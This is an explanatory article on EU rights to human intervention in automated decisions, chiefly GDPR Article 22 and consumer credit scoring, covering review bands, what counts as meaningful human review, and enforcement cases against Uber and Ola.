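# Rights to human intervention in automated decisions, and how much human review they require

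## How firms divide decisions between software and people

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends to someone or whether an online shop lets a customer pay by invoice. European Union law gives these people certain rights to human intervention, meaning the involvement of a person who can examine a case and change its outcome. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, is the main source of these rights and restricts decisions that software makes alone. Article 18 of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, has also provided such rights for consumer loans since 20 November 2026.

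Neither provision specifies how many cases people must examine, so the amount of human work these rights create depends partly on how firms divide cases between software and people. That division is easy to follow in consumer lending.

### One loan application

*Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* (Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ, 2026) draws on interviews with bankers, credit brokers and consumer advisers to describe how a consumer loan application usually proceeds at a local cooperative bank in Germany. The adviser first enters the applicant's name, date and place of birth, nationality and address, because anti-money-laundering law requires the bank to identify her. Income and spending come next. The software checks the entries against one another, so an applicant who owns no home and reports no rent must explain why. For general living costs, the software usually applies a lump sum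 instead of her actual spending. Once she consents to the use of her data, it queries a credit bureau for her existing debts.

A credit bureau collects payment data and sells lenders and other firms scores that forecast payment behaviour. The Hamburg research institute iff (2024) counts about 20 bureaus in Germany, of which SCHUFA, with data on 68 million people, is the most prominent. In the institute's survey, 49 of the 50 banks query at least one bureau. *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung* (Damar-Blanken, Riechert and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bureau's files contain neither income nor regular spending, so its score cannot show whether the woman can afford this loan. The lender has to assess that and make the decision. Two thirds of the surveyed banks use their own scoring system for this assessment.

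A score reduces the applicant's file to a number. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in a US bank supervisor's manual dating back to March 2007, describes the classic way to build one. The modeller takes a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad. The modeller then narrows hundreds of candidate characteristics to a short list, which might include earlier payment behaviour, current debt and time with the same employer. Each possible answer earns points, and the applicant's total is her score. In systems that use machine learning, the software derives the characteristics and their weights from the training data, without a person fixing them in advance. Either way, the score mainly ranks her against other borrowers.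 The lender has to compare scores with its own record of losses before it can read them as probabilities of default.

### Two cutoffs and three outcomes

A cutoff is a score at which the treatment of a case changes. With a single cutoff, the software can approve everyone at or above it and refuse everyone below. The FDIC notes that some banks instead set a range of scores in which a person gives the application additional review. With these two cutoffs, the software approves applications above the upper one and refuses those below the lower one, and a person reviews every case in the range between them, called the review band.

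In an illustrative example from MeridianLink, a vendor of lending software, a lender approves applications with an expected bad rate (the share of loans that go wrong) under 3.7 percent and declines those with a rate over 9.6 percent.

| Expected bad rate | Treatment | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3.7% | Approval | 45% |
| 3.7% to 9.6% | Referral to a person | 25% |
| Over 9.6% | Refusal | 30% |

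If the woman's score corresponds to a bad rate of 6 percent, a credit officer opens her file, may ask for more payslips, and decides. Software could have approved the loan within minutes at 2 percent, or refused it just as quickly at 12 percent without anyone at the bank reading her application.

Fixed rules can also override the credit score. Some banks refuse a loan if the applicant has any negative entry at a credit bureau, such as an unpaid bill. Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ report that some of them stop processing a broker's application as soon as they find such an entry. iff surveyed 50 banks and 50 online retailers and could classify 80 of them by how they used bureau data. Of these, 36 refused applicants with a negative entry, 30 relied mainly on the score, and 14 gave the bureau's information less weight.

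The lender chooses the width of the band and can easily change it in the software. Oracle's product documentation page *Credit Score Models* describes a single checkbox that determines whether the score's grade sets an application's status or the application is marked for review. HES FinTech's *What determines the process* lists one setting that requires an employee to check the application before scoring and another that controls whether an underwriter, who judges credit risk, must make the final decision.

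### Why lenders refer cases, and why they would like to refer fewer

One more fact about an applicant rarely changes the decision when the credit score is very high or very low, but it often can when the score is in the middle. The expected profit on the loan is then close to zero, and a document or telephone call may make it positive or negative. The FDIC acknowledges that scores "at best, only approximate risk", and they are least accurate for people who differ from the average borrower. One of iff's interviewees described a successful entrepreneur in his early twenties who held many credit cards because he had stakes in several companies. The cards lowered his score because they were unusual for his comparison group. For young people and immigrants, there is often too little data for a reliable forecast.

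Other files are wrong, for example because a criminal took out credit in someone else's name or a bureau attached a debt to the wrong person. One bank told Damar-Blanken and colleagues that applications customers complete online contain more errors than those from a branch, because a conversation clears up confusion sooner. Lenders run separate scores to detect possible fraud, and a suspicious application gives them another reason to have someone check the documents.

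The review band catches only some of these mistakes. A false record of default can push a score below the lower cutoff or trigger a fixed rule, and then no person reviews the application. How often this happens is unknown, because refused applicants can't show that they would have repaid. The banks in iff's survey estimated on average that 6.6 percent of their refusals were unjustified, with answers from 0 to 20 percent. In interviews, someone from a credit bureau guessed 0.01 percent and someone from a financial services firm guessed 10 to 30 percent. These figures are impressions, and the bureau has an interest in a low one. Lenders have little reason to look for unjustified refusals. 56 percent of the banks would rather risk an unjustified refusal than an unjustified approval, since a default usually costs more than a lost customer.

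Human review does not always improve a decision. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process*, on American mortgage lending, reports the concern that overrides and second reviews bring subjective judgment back into a process that lenders value for its objectivity. It also reports the opposite concern, that an applicant may have no chance to correct inaccurate data before the lender relies on it. *Application auto-decisioning* (2012), advice to lenders from the credit bureau Experian, notes that underwriters of large loans tend to apply their own approach to each deal, which makes consistency harder.

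Cost is the stronger reason to narrow the band. Much of the expense of handling an application is the same for a small loan as for a large one, so an hour of an underwriter's time can use up the profit on a small loan. Experian similarly noted that large loans can be reviewed manually and still be profitable. German practice fits this pattern. In 2019 the trade journal bank und markt described automated decisions as standard in retail lending, with mortgages and business loans lagging behind. Buy-now-pay-later firms, which often lend small sums, have automated the most. Damar-Blanken and colleagues found that these firms' credit checks are fully automated and use machine learning, though this finding rests largely on an interview with one provider.

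Speed can also be a reason to use software. When one cooperative bank passes an application to another, the answer can take up to a week. Many cooperative banks also broker loans for a partner bank, whose software collects the data, processes the application and decides immediately, with no person involved. According to a banker whom Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ interviewed, many customers choose the partner bank's loan because the decision is faster.

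Better models also reduce the need for human review, because a score that separates good risks from bad ones more sharply leaves fewer doubtful applicants. In another of MeridianLink's examples, a lender with a score built for its own customers can approve 70 percent of applicants at an expected bad rate of 0.5 percent, or approve 40 percent at 0.2 percent. Even the FDIC's older advice on doubtful cases would reduce human review. When a bank uses two scores, an applicant may pass one cutoff and fail the other. The manual recommends that the bank track losses for each combination of scores and then adjust the cutoffs, so that software can settle more of these cases.

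German banks differ in how often they combine standardised checks with individual review. In a survey of 51 banks that Damar-Blanken and colleagues report, 39 percent said they do so often, 24 percent rarely, 12 percent very rarely and 10 percent never. The remaining 14 percent or so had no standardised check. These are shares of banks, not applications, so a bank that answered "often" may still send only a minority of its applications to a person.

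### Who makes and applies the rules

The GDPR is a regulation, so it binds banks, bureaus and other firms directly in every EU country. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the draft that led to the revised credit rules, explains that a directive fixes the result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. Each country therefore needs its own law to carry out Article 18, and a borrower in Germany relies on the German law.

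Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Every member state has at least one, and it can investigate complaints, order a firm to change its practice and impose fines. People can also sue. If a case depends on an unclear point of EU law, the national court may ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret it, and a court whose decision cannot be appealed generally must. The national court then decides the dispute, but the interpretation binds courts throughout the EU, so a ruling about a German lender can change what a French or Polish lender has to do.

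The credit bureau and the lender are in different positions under these rules. The lender deals with the applicant and sends her the refusal. The bureau is usually not a party to the loan contract, although its score may have decided the outcome. The applicant may not know which of the two to approach.

### Two ways to require a person

A legislator who wants people involved in automated decisions can require either standing review or review on request. Standing review happens routinely, without anyone asking for it. For example, the law might require an employee to examine every refusal before the firm sends it. Review on request happens only when the affected person asks, so software may decide every case as long as the firm has someone available for people who object.

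Reviewing every refusal and reviewing only on request produce very different amounts of work. Of every 1,000 applications, the lender in MeridianLink's first example already sends 250 to a person. Reviewing every refusal would add 300 files. Reviewing on request would add between 0 and 300, depending on how many refused applicants know that software made the decision, know that they can ask for a review, and think it worth the trouble. Unlike the band, review on request can reach people with very low scores. It also lets an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt point out the mistake, which a credit officer reading the same file might well miss.

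A law can also lead to standing human review indirectly. If it restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no human has real influence on the outcome, a firm may add people to the process to avoid the restriction.

The European rights may require firms to have people review a steady share of cases, or may only require them to add a review when someone asks for one. These two readings have different effects on the review share, the proportion of all cases that a person examines by either route. A duty of standing review sets a minimum for that share, however good the models become. If the law requires review only on request, a lender may shrink the band of cases it routinely sends to reviewers to nothing, and the share then depends on how many people request a review.

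## What Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits and what it allows

Article 22 of the GDPR bans important decisions made by software alone, so it requires standing review by default, with a person taking part in each decision. A firm that can rely on one of three exceptions may leave the decision to software, and must provide human review only to people who ask for it.

### Which decisions the article covers

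Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union divided this into three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply: there must be a decision, software alone must make it, and it must have one of these effects.

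The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges in SCHUFA read the word broadly, so a firm cannot escape the rule by calling the result something else. They relied on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which says a decision "may include a measure". Recitals are not binding, but they help courts interpret the articles. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an analysis of the similar rule that preceded Article 22, argued that even a plan or a piece of advice can count if the organisation behind it is likely to act on it. The judges in SCHUFA went further and treated a credit bureau's score as a decision where the lender relies heavily on it.

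Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, "solely" would exclude almost every decision, because people write the software. Bygrave therefore suggested asking whether a person actively exercises real influence on the outcome, which an employee who signs whatever the software produces does not do.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by cancelling a contract or denying child benefit. Refusing someone a job or a university place can be similarly significant. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If software refuses a loan applicant at an expected bad rate of 12 percent, that refusal fits the example.

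It is less clear whether the ban covers approvals. Bygrave thought it extremely doubtful that the older rule applied to purely beneficial decisions. But Article 22 is not limited to adverse decisions, and a loan contract plainly changes the borrower's rights and duties. An approval can also leave the borrower worse off than she should be. In Bygrave's example, a bank's software offers someone a loan without considering details of her life that would have qualified her for a larger loan on better terms. Whether approvals count matters a good deal for standing review. In MeridianLink's example, the ban covers 750 of every 1,000 decisions if they count and 300 if they do not.

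The older rule also applied only when the software evaluated "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness. It covered an automated analysis of a customer's payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal to dispense money from an empty account. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, note that scholars disagree about whether Article 22 still requires such an evaluation. A German legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, holds that it requires at least a minimal one, which excludes a door lock that only compares fingerprints. The disagreement hardly affects lending, because even a fixed rule that refuses everyone with a negative bureau entry judges people by their payment history and so probably falls under the article on either view.

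### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule in Article 22 comes from France's data protection act of 1978, which Bygrave quotes in translation. Under that act, courts could not use automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality as a basis for any decision that assessed human conduct. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. People could also find out and dispute the data and logic used against them. Spain and Portugal were among the few countries that adopted similar rules in the following years.

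At France's insistence, the EU included a version in Directive 95/46, the 1995 data protection law that the GDPR later replaced. While drafting the directive in 1990, the European Commission argued that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, and that they cannot do so when an institution looks only at their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that staff may give a computer's result too much weight because it appears objective, and abandon their own responsibility.

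The Commission also explained in 1992 that, under its draft, a bank could approve loans on the basis of a score alone. If the score was negative, the bank would have to protect the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its final answer until it had done a "flesh and blood" study of the case. A bank that followed this example would have had a person review every refusal.

The final text, Article 15 of the directive, was weaker. It required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to such decisions. As Bygrave pointed out, a state could comply by letting people object, so software could still decide whenever nobody objected. Thouvenin and colleagues report that Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland nevertheless enacted bans, while the United Kingdom created a right to object and Italy combined the two. The directive also had a generous exception for contracts. Software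 could decide "in the course of" entering into or performing a contract if the person got what she had asked for, or if suitable measures protected her interests. The directive's example of such a measure was an arrangement that let her put her point of view, with no mention of a human reviewer.

The GDPR tightened both points. A decision now has to be "necessary" for the contract, and the person has an express right to human intervention. But the GDPR also added explicit consent as a new exception. Mendoza and Bygrave's chapter *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017) concludes that Article 22 offers stronger protection than its predecessor, at least on its face.

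### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke

Article 22(1) kept the directive's ambiguous phrase "the right not to be subject to a decision". If the paragraph is a prohibition, a firm needs an exception before it lets software decide anything significant. If it is a right that people must invoke, the firm can automate freely and has to decide without the software only when someone objects and no exception applies. Article 22 would then never require routine human review.

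The wording supports the second reading. Paragraph 1 refers to a right in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and its chapter is titled "Rights of the data subject", the GDPR's term for the person whose data a firm uses. A directive on data protection in law enforcement, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit such decisions, so the EU could have written a ban here too. The GDPR also requires firms to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". Thouvenin and colleagues argue that it would be odd to make firms announce something they may not do. A defender of the ban can reply that the duty concerns decisions made under an exception. Thouvenin and colleagues answer that it should then refer to paragraph 2, where the exceptions are.

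The best argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition is its exception for consent. If people had to object to automated decisions, those who were happy with one could stay silent, and there would be no reason to ask for their consent. Thouvenin and colleagues favour reading the article as a right to object but accept that this argument is powerful. They are less persuaded that a right to object would make the separate right to human intervention in paragraph 3 superfluous. They think the two rights would cover different cases, since people could object where no exception applied and ask for human intervention where one did.

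Another argument for a prohibition is practical, since a right to object helps only people who know that software has judged them and are willing to act. Thouvenin and colleagues counter that people have more autonomy if they can choose between a person and a machine. They also note that software now often decides better than people, and that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, generally permitted such systems. These are reasonable arguments about what the law should be, but they are weaker evidence of what legislators meant in 2016, and a proposal from 2021 is very weak evidence of that.

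Most scholars read Article 22 as a prohibition, and one Austrian and two Dutch courts had endorsed that reading without explaining why. Data protection authorities took the same view. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, for example, tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing covered by Article 22 is lawful only under one of the three exceptions.

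The Court of Justice settled the matter in 2023, when it held that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that nobody has to invoke it individually. The Court devoted only a short paragraph to this point, citing the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, and did not discuss the scholars' arguments in detail. But it relied on the point to conclude that scoring of the kind at issue is unlawful unless an exception applies.

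A firm without an exception therefore breaks the law as soon as software makes a significant decision, even if the decision was correct and the person affected never complains. An authority can fine the firm for this. To comply, the firm can abandon the system or give people a real part in the decisions. If it involves people, it needs enough of them to do this in every case the article covers.

### The three exceptions

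Under Article 22(2), a firm may make a fully automated decision about a person if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it, or if they have given explicit consent. The firm must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its principles on accuracy and fairness, and needs one of the general legal grounds for using personal data.

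**Authorisation by law.** A law may authorise automated decisions if it also contains suitable measures to protect the people concerned. Recital 71 mentions laws against fraud and tax evasion as examples. The Court of Justice has ruled that the law must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the decision, even though Article 22(3), which lists the right to human intervention, refers only to the exceptions for contracts and consent. The law must also oblige firms to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccuracies, keep the risk of errors low, secure the data and prevent discrimination.

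Member states cannot use this exception to lower the GDPR's general standards either. Some uses of data are lawful only if the firm's interests outweigh the person's, and a national law cannot decide that comparison in advance. The German court in the SCHUFA case had to examine whether Germany's provision on credit scoring met these conditions.

**Explicit consent** under the GDPR must be informed and freely given. The second condition is difficult to meet if a lender offers no alternative to an automated decision. If it does offer one, an employee has to be available to decide the applications of people who refuse consent. The lender therefore still needs staff, although they may have few cases if most applicants consent.

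**Necessity for a contract** is the obvious exception for a lender, since a loan is a contract. It suits a credit bureau much less well, because the contract has to be between the person and the firm that makes the decision.

### What the safeguards require

When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to this list, but Article 22 does not mention one.

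None of this requires a person to look at the case before the refusal goes out. The right to contest a decision applies only after the decision is made, so software can refuse the applicant, and an employee needs to open her file only if she contests the refusal. The reviewer must be able to change the decision but may also confirm it.

| Legal position of the firm | When a person must take part |
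|---|---|
| No exception applies | In every decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Decision necessary for a contract | When the person asks |
| Explicit consent | When the person asks, or has refused consent |
| Authorisation by law | At least when the person asks; the law may require more |

How many people ask for human review depends partly on what the firm tells them and when, so two lenders with the same software and the same refusals could receive very different numbers of requests. A firm must tell people that it uses automated decisions of this kind and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. When it collects data from the applicant herself, it must do this at the time of collection, typically when she fills in the form. She may not read the notice closely, and may have forgotten it by the time she receives a refusal. Data protection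 authorities recommend, as good practice, that the message delivering the decision include a link to an appeals process, a deadline for the review and a named contact, but Article 22(3) does not explicitly require this.

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and a few similar matters. Software may base a decision on such data only if one of the three exceptions applies and, in addition, either the person has explicitly consented to this use of the data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. A lender that relies on contractual necessity therefore cannot let its software count an applicant's illness against her without her explicit consent or such a law.

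This can affect lenders that never ask about health or religion. Authorities also treat information as sensitive when a firm infers it from other data, such as someone's state of health from her food shopping. A lender's software that reads bank statements may find union dues, donations to a church and payments to a clinic. The lender then has to keep the software from using them, obtain explicit consent or have a person make the decision.

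### How far "necessary for a contract" reaches

Neither the strictest nor the loosest reading of "necessary" in the contract exception is convincing. Hardly any lender could use the exception if it required that no person could have made the decision, since bank employees decided on loans long before software did. But if automation only has to make lending cheaper or more convenient, nearly every lender qualifies, and the prohibition loses most of its effect in the field from which recital 71 takes its example.

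Data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly. In their view, a firm must show that no other effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They have also interpreted the word in Article 6, the GDPR's general list of legal grounds, which allows data use that is necessary for a contract. There, they accept that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent and reduce missed payments, but hold that these advantages alone do not make it necessary. A firm also cannot make automated decisions necessary by mentioning them in its terms and conditions.

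The authorities accept that a large number of cases may make automation necessary. For example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one position may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. They also describe a lender that rejects an application based on a score and gives the applicant contact details so that she can have the refusal reconsidered. They do not say which exception the lender relies on, but the example makes sense only if some automated credit refusals are lawful.

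The volume of applications is also the best argument lenders have, although it is weaker for them than for the employer. The employer has one job to fill however many people apply. A lender earns money on the loans it grants, so more applications normally bring more income to pay reviewers. The argument is more persuasive for very small loans, which earn too little to pay for much review. Some lenders would stop offering these loans if the law required a person to review each one. The main disagreement is over whether that makes automation necessary for the contract or only for the lender's business model.

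How fast a credit decision needs to be depends on the product. A shopper who wants to pay by invoice at an online checkout has little use for an answer the next morning. Someone borrowing for a new kitchen can wait a day, even if she would rather not. Many cooperative bank customers choose the partner bank's faster loan, but this shows only that they prefer speed, not that they need it.

Consistency is the weakest of the three. A lender can get much of this benefit from the kind of less intrusive method the authorities have in mind, such as letting the software recommend a decision and requiring an employee to give reasons for departing from it.

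All three arguments are stronger for approvals than for refusals. A lender could approve good applications within seconds and have an employee check the rest before refusing them. Applicants with high scores would wait no longer than they do now, and the employee would have far fewer extra files to check than if approvals also needed a person. This is close to what the Commission had in mind in 1992. A lender that also wants to automate refusals has to explain why this arrangement would not work, and for an ordinary instalment loan I expect its main reason would be cost.

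The SCHUFA ruling does not resolve this question, because the German court had asked about authorisation by law, not contracts. Some proposals would rewrite the necessity test, but under the current wording a lender takes a legal risk if it relies on this ground to let software refuse applicants. If an authority or court rejects its argument and no other exception applies, review on request is no longer enough, and the lender needs to involve a person in every decision that the prohibition covers.

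## What counts as real human involvement in a decision

European regulators and courts require meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the authority, competence and information to reach a different result. A lender does not meet this requirement by having an employee confirm whatever the software proposes, even though that is the cheapest way to involve a person in every decision.

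The strictness of this test largely determines how much staff time standing review takes. An employee who spends 20 seconds on each refusal can review 1,350 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. One who reads the file, checks the payslips and calls the applicant might need 20 minutes or more for each, and would finish about 20 a day.

### Authority, competence and information

The EU's data protection authorities set out the test in joint guidelines finalised in 2018 (WP251). If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. For a review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the guidelines' example of a decision that passes, software produces what amounts to a recommendation, and a person reviews it, takes other factors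 into account and makes the final decision. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish authority (AEPD), repeats these criteria and adds that participation has to be active, not symbolic.

WP251 covers this in only a few lines. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft published in March of that year by the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, supplies much of the missing detail. The authority published the final guidance in July, and its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists the same four headings as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The guidance is not binding, and the draft warns against using it as a checklist.

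Formal authority to overrule the software has little effect if it is hard to use. In one of the hypothetical Dutch examples, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever explained to the manager how to change the entry. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups, and staff could correct the result. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change. A trainer warned staff in the pilot that the ministry would check corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves". Research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022), cited by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that staff rarely went against the software.

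A lender can unintentionally create the same problem by making a credit officer write a justification for every refusal she reverses but not for those she confirms, because confirming is then easier. Requiring reasons in both cases removes that difference but adds time to every file.

A competent reviewer understands both the decision and the software. The Dutch authority expects reviewers to know at least roughly how the software reaches a result, which inputs matter most and how often it is wrong. The authority also asks whether they could make the decision without the software. Few people can both explain a machine-learning model and judge a self-employed credit applicant's accounts, so the authority suggests using a team in such cases. An Austrian court has ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept the software's results uncritically.

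The information reviewers can consider is probably the criterion with the most practical effect. The Dutch authority thinks a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider anything beyond the data the software used. In one of its examples, software flags an unusually high amount as possible fraud, but a person sees a misplaced comma. In others, an address field is empty because the authorities protect that person's address, and a warehouse worker clocked in late because of a dental appointment. A credit officer who sees only the score and the bureau data behind it could not tell that a debt belonged to a stranger without asking the applicant or the creditor.

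Giving reviewers more information also has drawbacks. Hundreds of data points can overwhelm them, and requesting more documents burdens the applicant. The order and appearance of the data also influence reviewers. A red risk score suggests fraud before the reviewer has read anything, and people's judgments tend to stay close to the first figure they see.

The ICO, the British authority, adds requirements on timing and coverage in its March draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026). British law now allows more automation than the GDPR, but it still defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. The ICO wants the reviewer to act before the firm applies the decision, while it can still change. It also wants the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person, because spot checks leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the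 software or typing in the data does not count as involvement in the software's later decisions. The firm should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The guidance was still a draft in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Regulators differ on whether human review must also improve decisions. The ICO treats a person's ability to exercise real influence as the critical point. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Better decisions are a sensible goal for an organisation designing a review process, but the wording of Article 22 doesn't require them. If a credit officer has real influence over a decision, the prohibition doesn't apply, even if the officer has poor judgment.

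### What a firm can show, and what the figures hide

Most organisations that use AI say that someone checks its outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a British government survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI reported checking, 67 percent reported significant checking, and only 2 percent reported no oversight. It also says that 2 percent of automated decision-making uses in British finance are fully autonomous.

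The ICO's findings on recruitment give reason to doubt such answers. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most of the employers it examined believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that the software was in practice making the decisions. In one case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

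The ICO does not give the share of rejections that managers handled this way. A manager with one vacancy has less reason than a lender to read the weakest applications, but both have more files than they have time to read. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's authorities cooperate, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement action in 2027, so the authorities will soon know more about the field.

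A firm that wants to prove its reviewers have real influence can start with the time they spend on each case. Very short times are strong evidence that they lack it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, quotes a study of social media moderators who typically had only a few seconds for each piece of content. The researcher thought it hard to call them decision makers. The authority gives no minimum time, because the right amount depends on the decision.

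An average review time can easily mislead. Suppose an employee reviews the 300 refusals from MeridianLink's example in one working day, an average of 90 seconds each. She may have spent 90 seconds on every file, or 30 seconds on each of 270 files and more than ten minutes on each of the other 30. The second pattern could be good practice if she picked the right 30, or it could mean that 270 people got no real review. An authority would therefore need the time for each file. Even then, a long time may only mean that the file was open on her screen while she did something else.

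Another common measure is the reversal rate, the proportion of reviewed refusals that the reviewer changes. The Dutch authority calls such a count a starting point for further investigation, which is about as much as it can be. At the average rate of unjustified refusals that banks estimated in iff's survey, 6.6 percent, about 20 of the 300 would be mistakes. Three very different reviewers might then produce these figures:

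| Reviewer | Refusals reversed | Reversal rate | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Reverses 20 files at random | 20 | 6.7% | About 1 of 20 |
| Finds every mistake | 20 | 6.7% | 20 of 20 |

A reversal rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, although it could also mean that the software is very good or that the firm sends reviewers only the clearest refusals. A higher rate proves that reviewers have influence, but not that they use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of American bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. A target for reversals would make the rate useless, because staff could meet it by approving a few borderline files.

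Tests with a known answer are more informative. The Dutch authority suggests a kind of mystery shopping, in which the firm plants misleading data or false results in the reviewers' work and counts how many they catch. For example, a lender could add an invented debt to a test file. Such tests show whether reviewers notice the types of error the firm thought to plant. They are less useful for assessing judgment, such as deciding whether an unusual but solvent applicant deserves a loan, and staff who expect a test may be more careful than usual.

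A lender can also have employees decide some cases before they see the score, then show it to them and record how often they change their minds. This directly measures how much employees defer to the score, but it doesn't show whether the employee or the score was right. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the software, as happened in Poland.

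### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22, for decisions that it said involved no human. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned conduct between 2018 and 2022. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaints to the French authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

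Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings, and temporarily blocked accounts flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), mentions two triggers: unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, if they persisted, to a permanent one. Blocked drivers could earn nothing through Uber, so the effect was significant. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the decisions as solely automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

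Uber called the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently block such accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it does not show how many people the conduct affected. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the authority has not published a total either. Rijo puts the fine at 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum of 4 percent.

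Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision as of the EDPB's October summary. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

Uber disputes the facts about permanent deactivations, which a court can settle by looking at the records. On temporary suspensions, it has responded publicly that they were short, which concerns how serious the effect was and does not show that anyone reviewed them. If a court finds that losing a few days' income is significant, Uber will need better evidence of human involvement than it has so far offered in public.

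The Uber appeal may not clarify the line between software that flags a case for a person and software that in effect decides it, although IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) expects regulators and courts to look to it for guidance. If nobody took part in a decision, the court has no need to ask how good the review was. The appeal can therefore help only if Uber proves that employees looked at the permanent deactivations and the judges then examine what those employees did. An earlier Dutch judgment is more useful for the many firms that do employ reviewers.

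### The Amsterdam judgments on symbolic involvement

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a case brought by drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. In Uber's review process, software detected suspicious patterns and a specialised risk team then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 a district court had accepted this as sufficient human involvement.

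The appeal judges held that Uber had not shown its employees' involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, so there was too little evidence that they had actually intervened. The judges therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how the software had reached those decisions.

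Uber's process, as described, looked better than what many lenders could offer, because it had a dedicated team and two people had to agree. It failed for lack of proof, and the judges did not have to find that the reviewers had approved everything. A lender in the same position would need to document who its reviewers are, what training they have and what they did in the individual case. An organisation chart or a written procedure would not be enough. The two-person rule may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because two employees who both trust the software will both agree with it.

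In a second judgment on the same day, the court ruled on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. Ola's software gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, which influenced the rides they received. The court held that this was automated decision-making too. A district court had ruled in 2021 that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were automated decisions, because no person had taken part in them.

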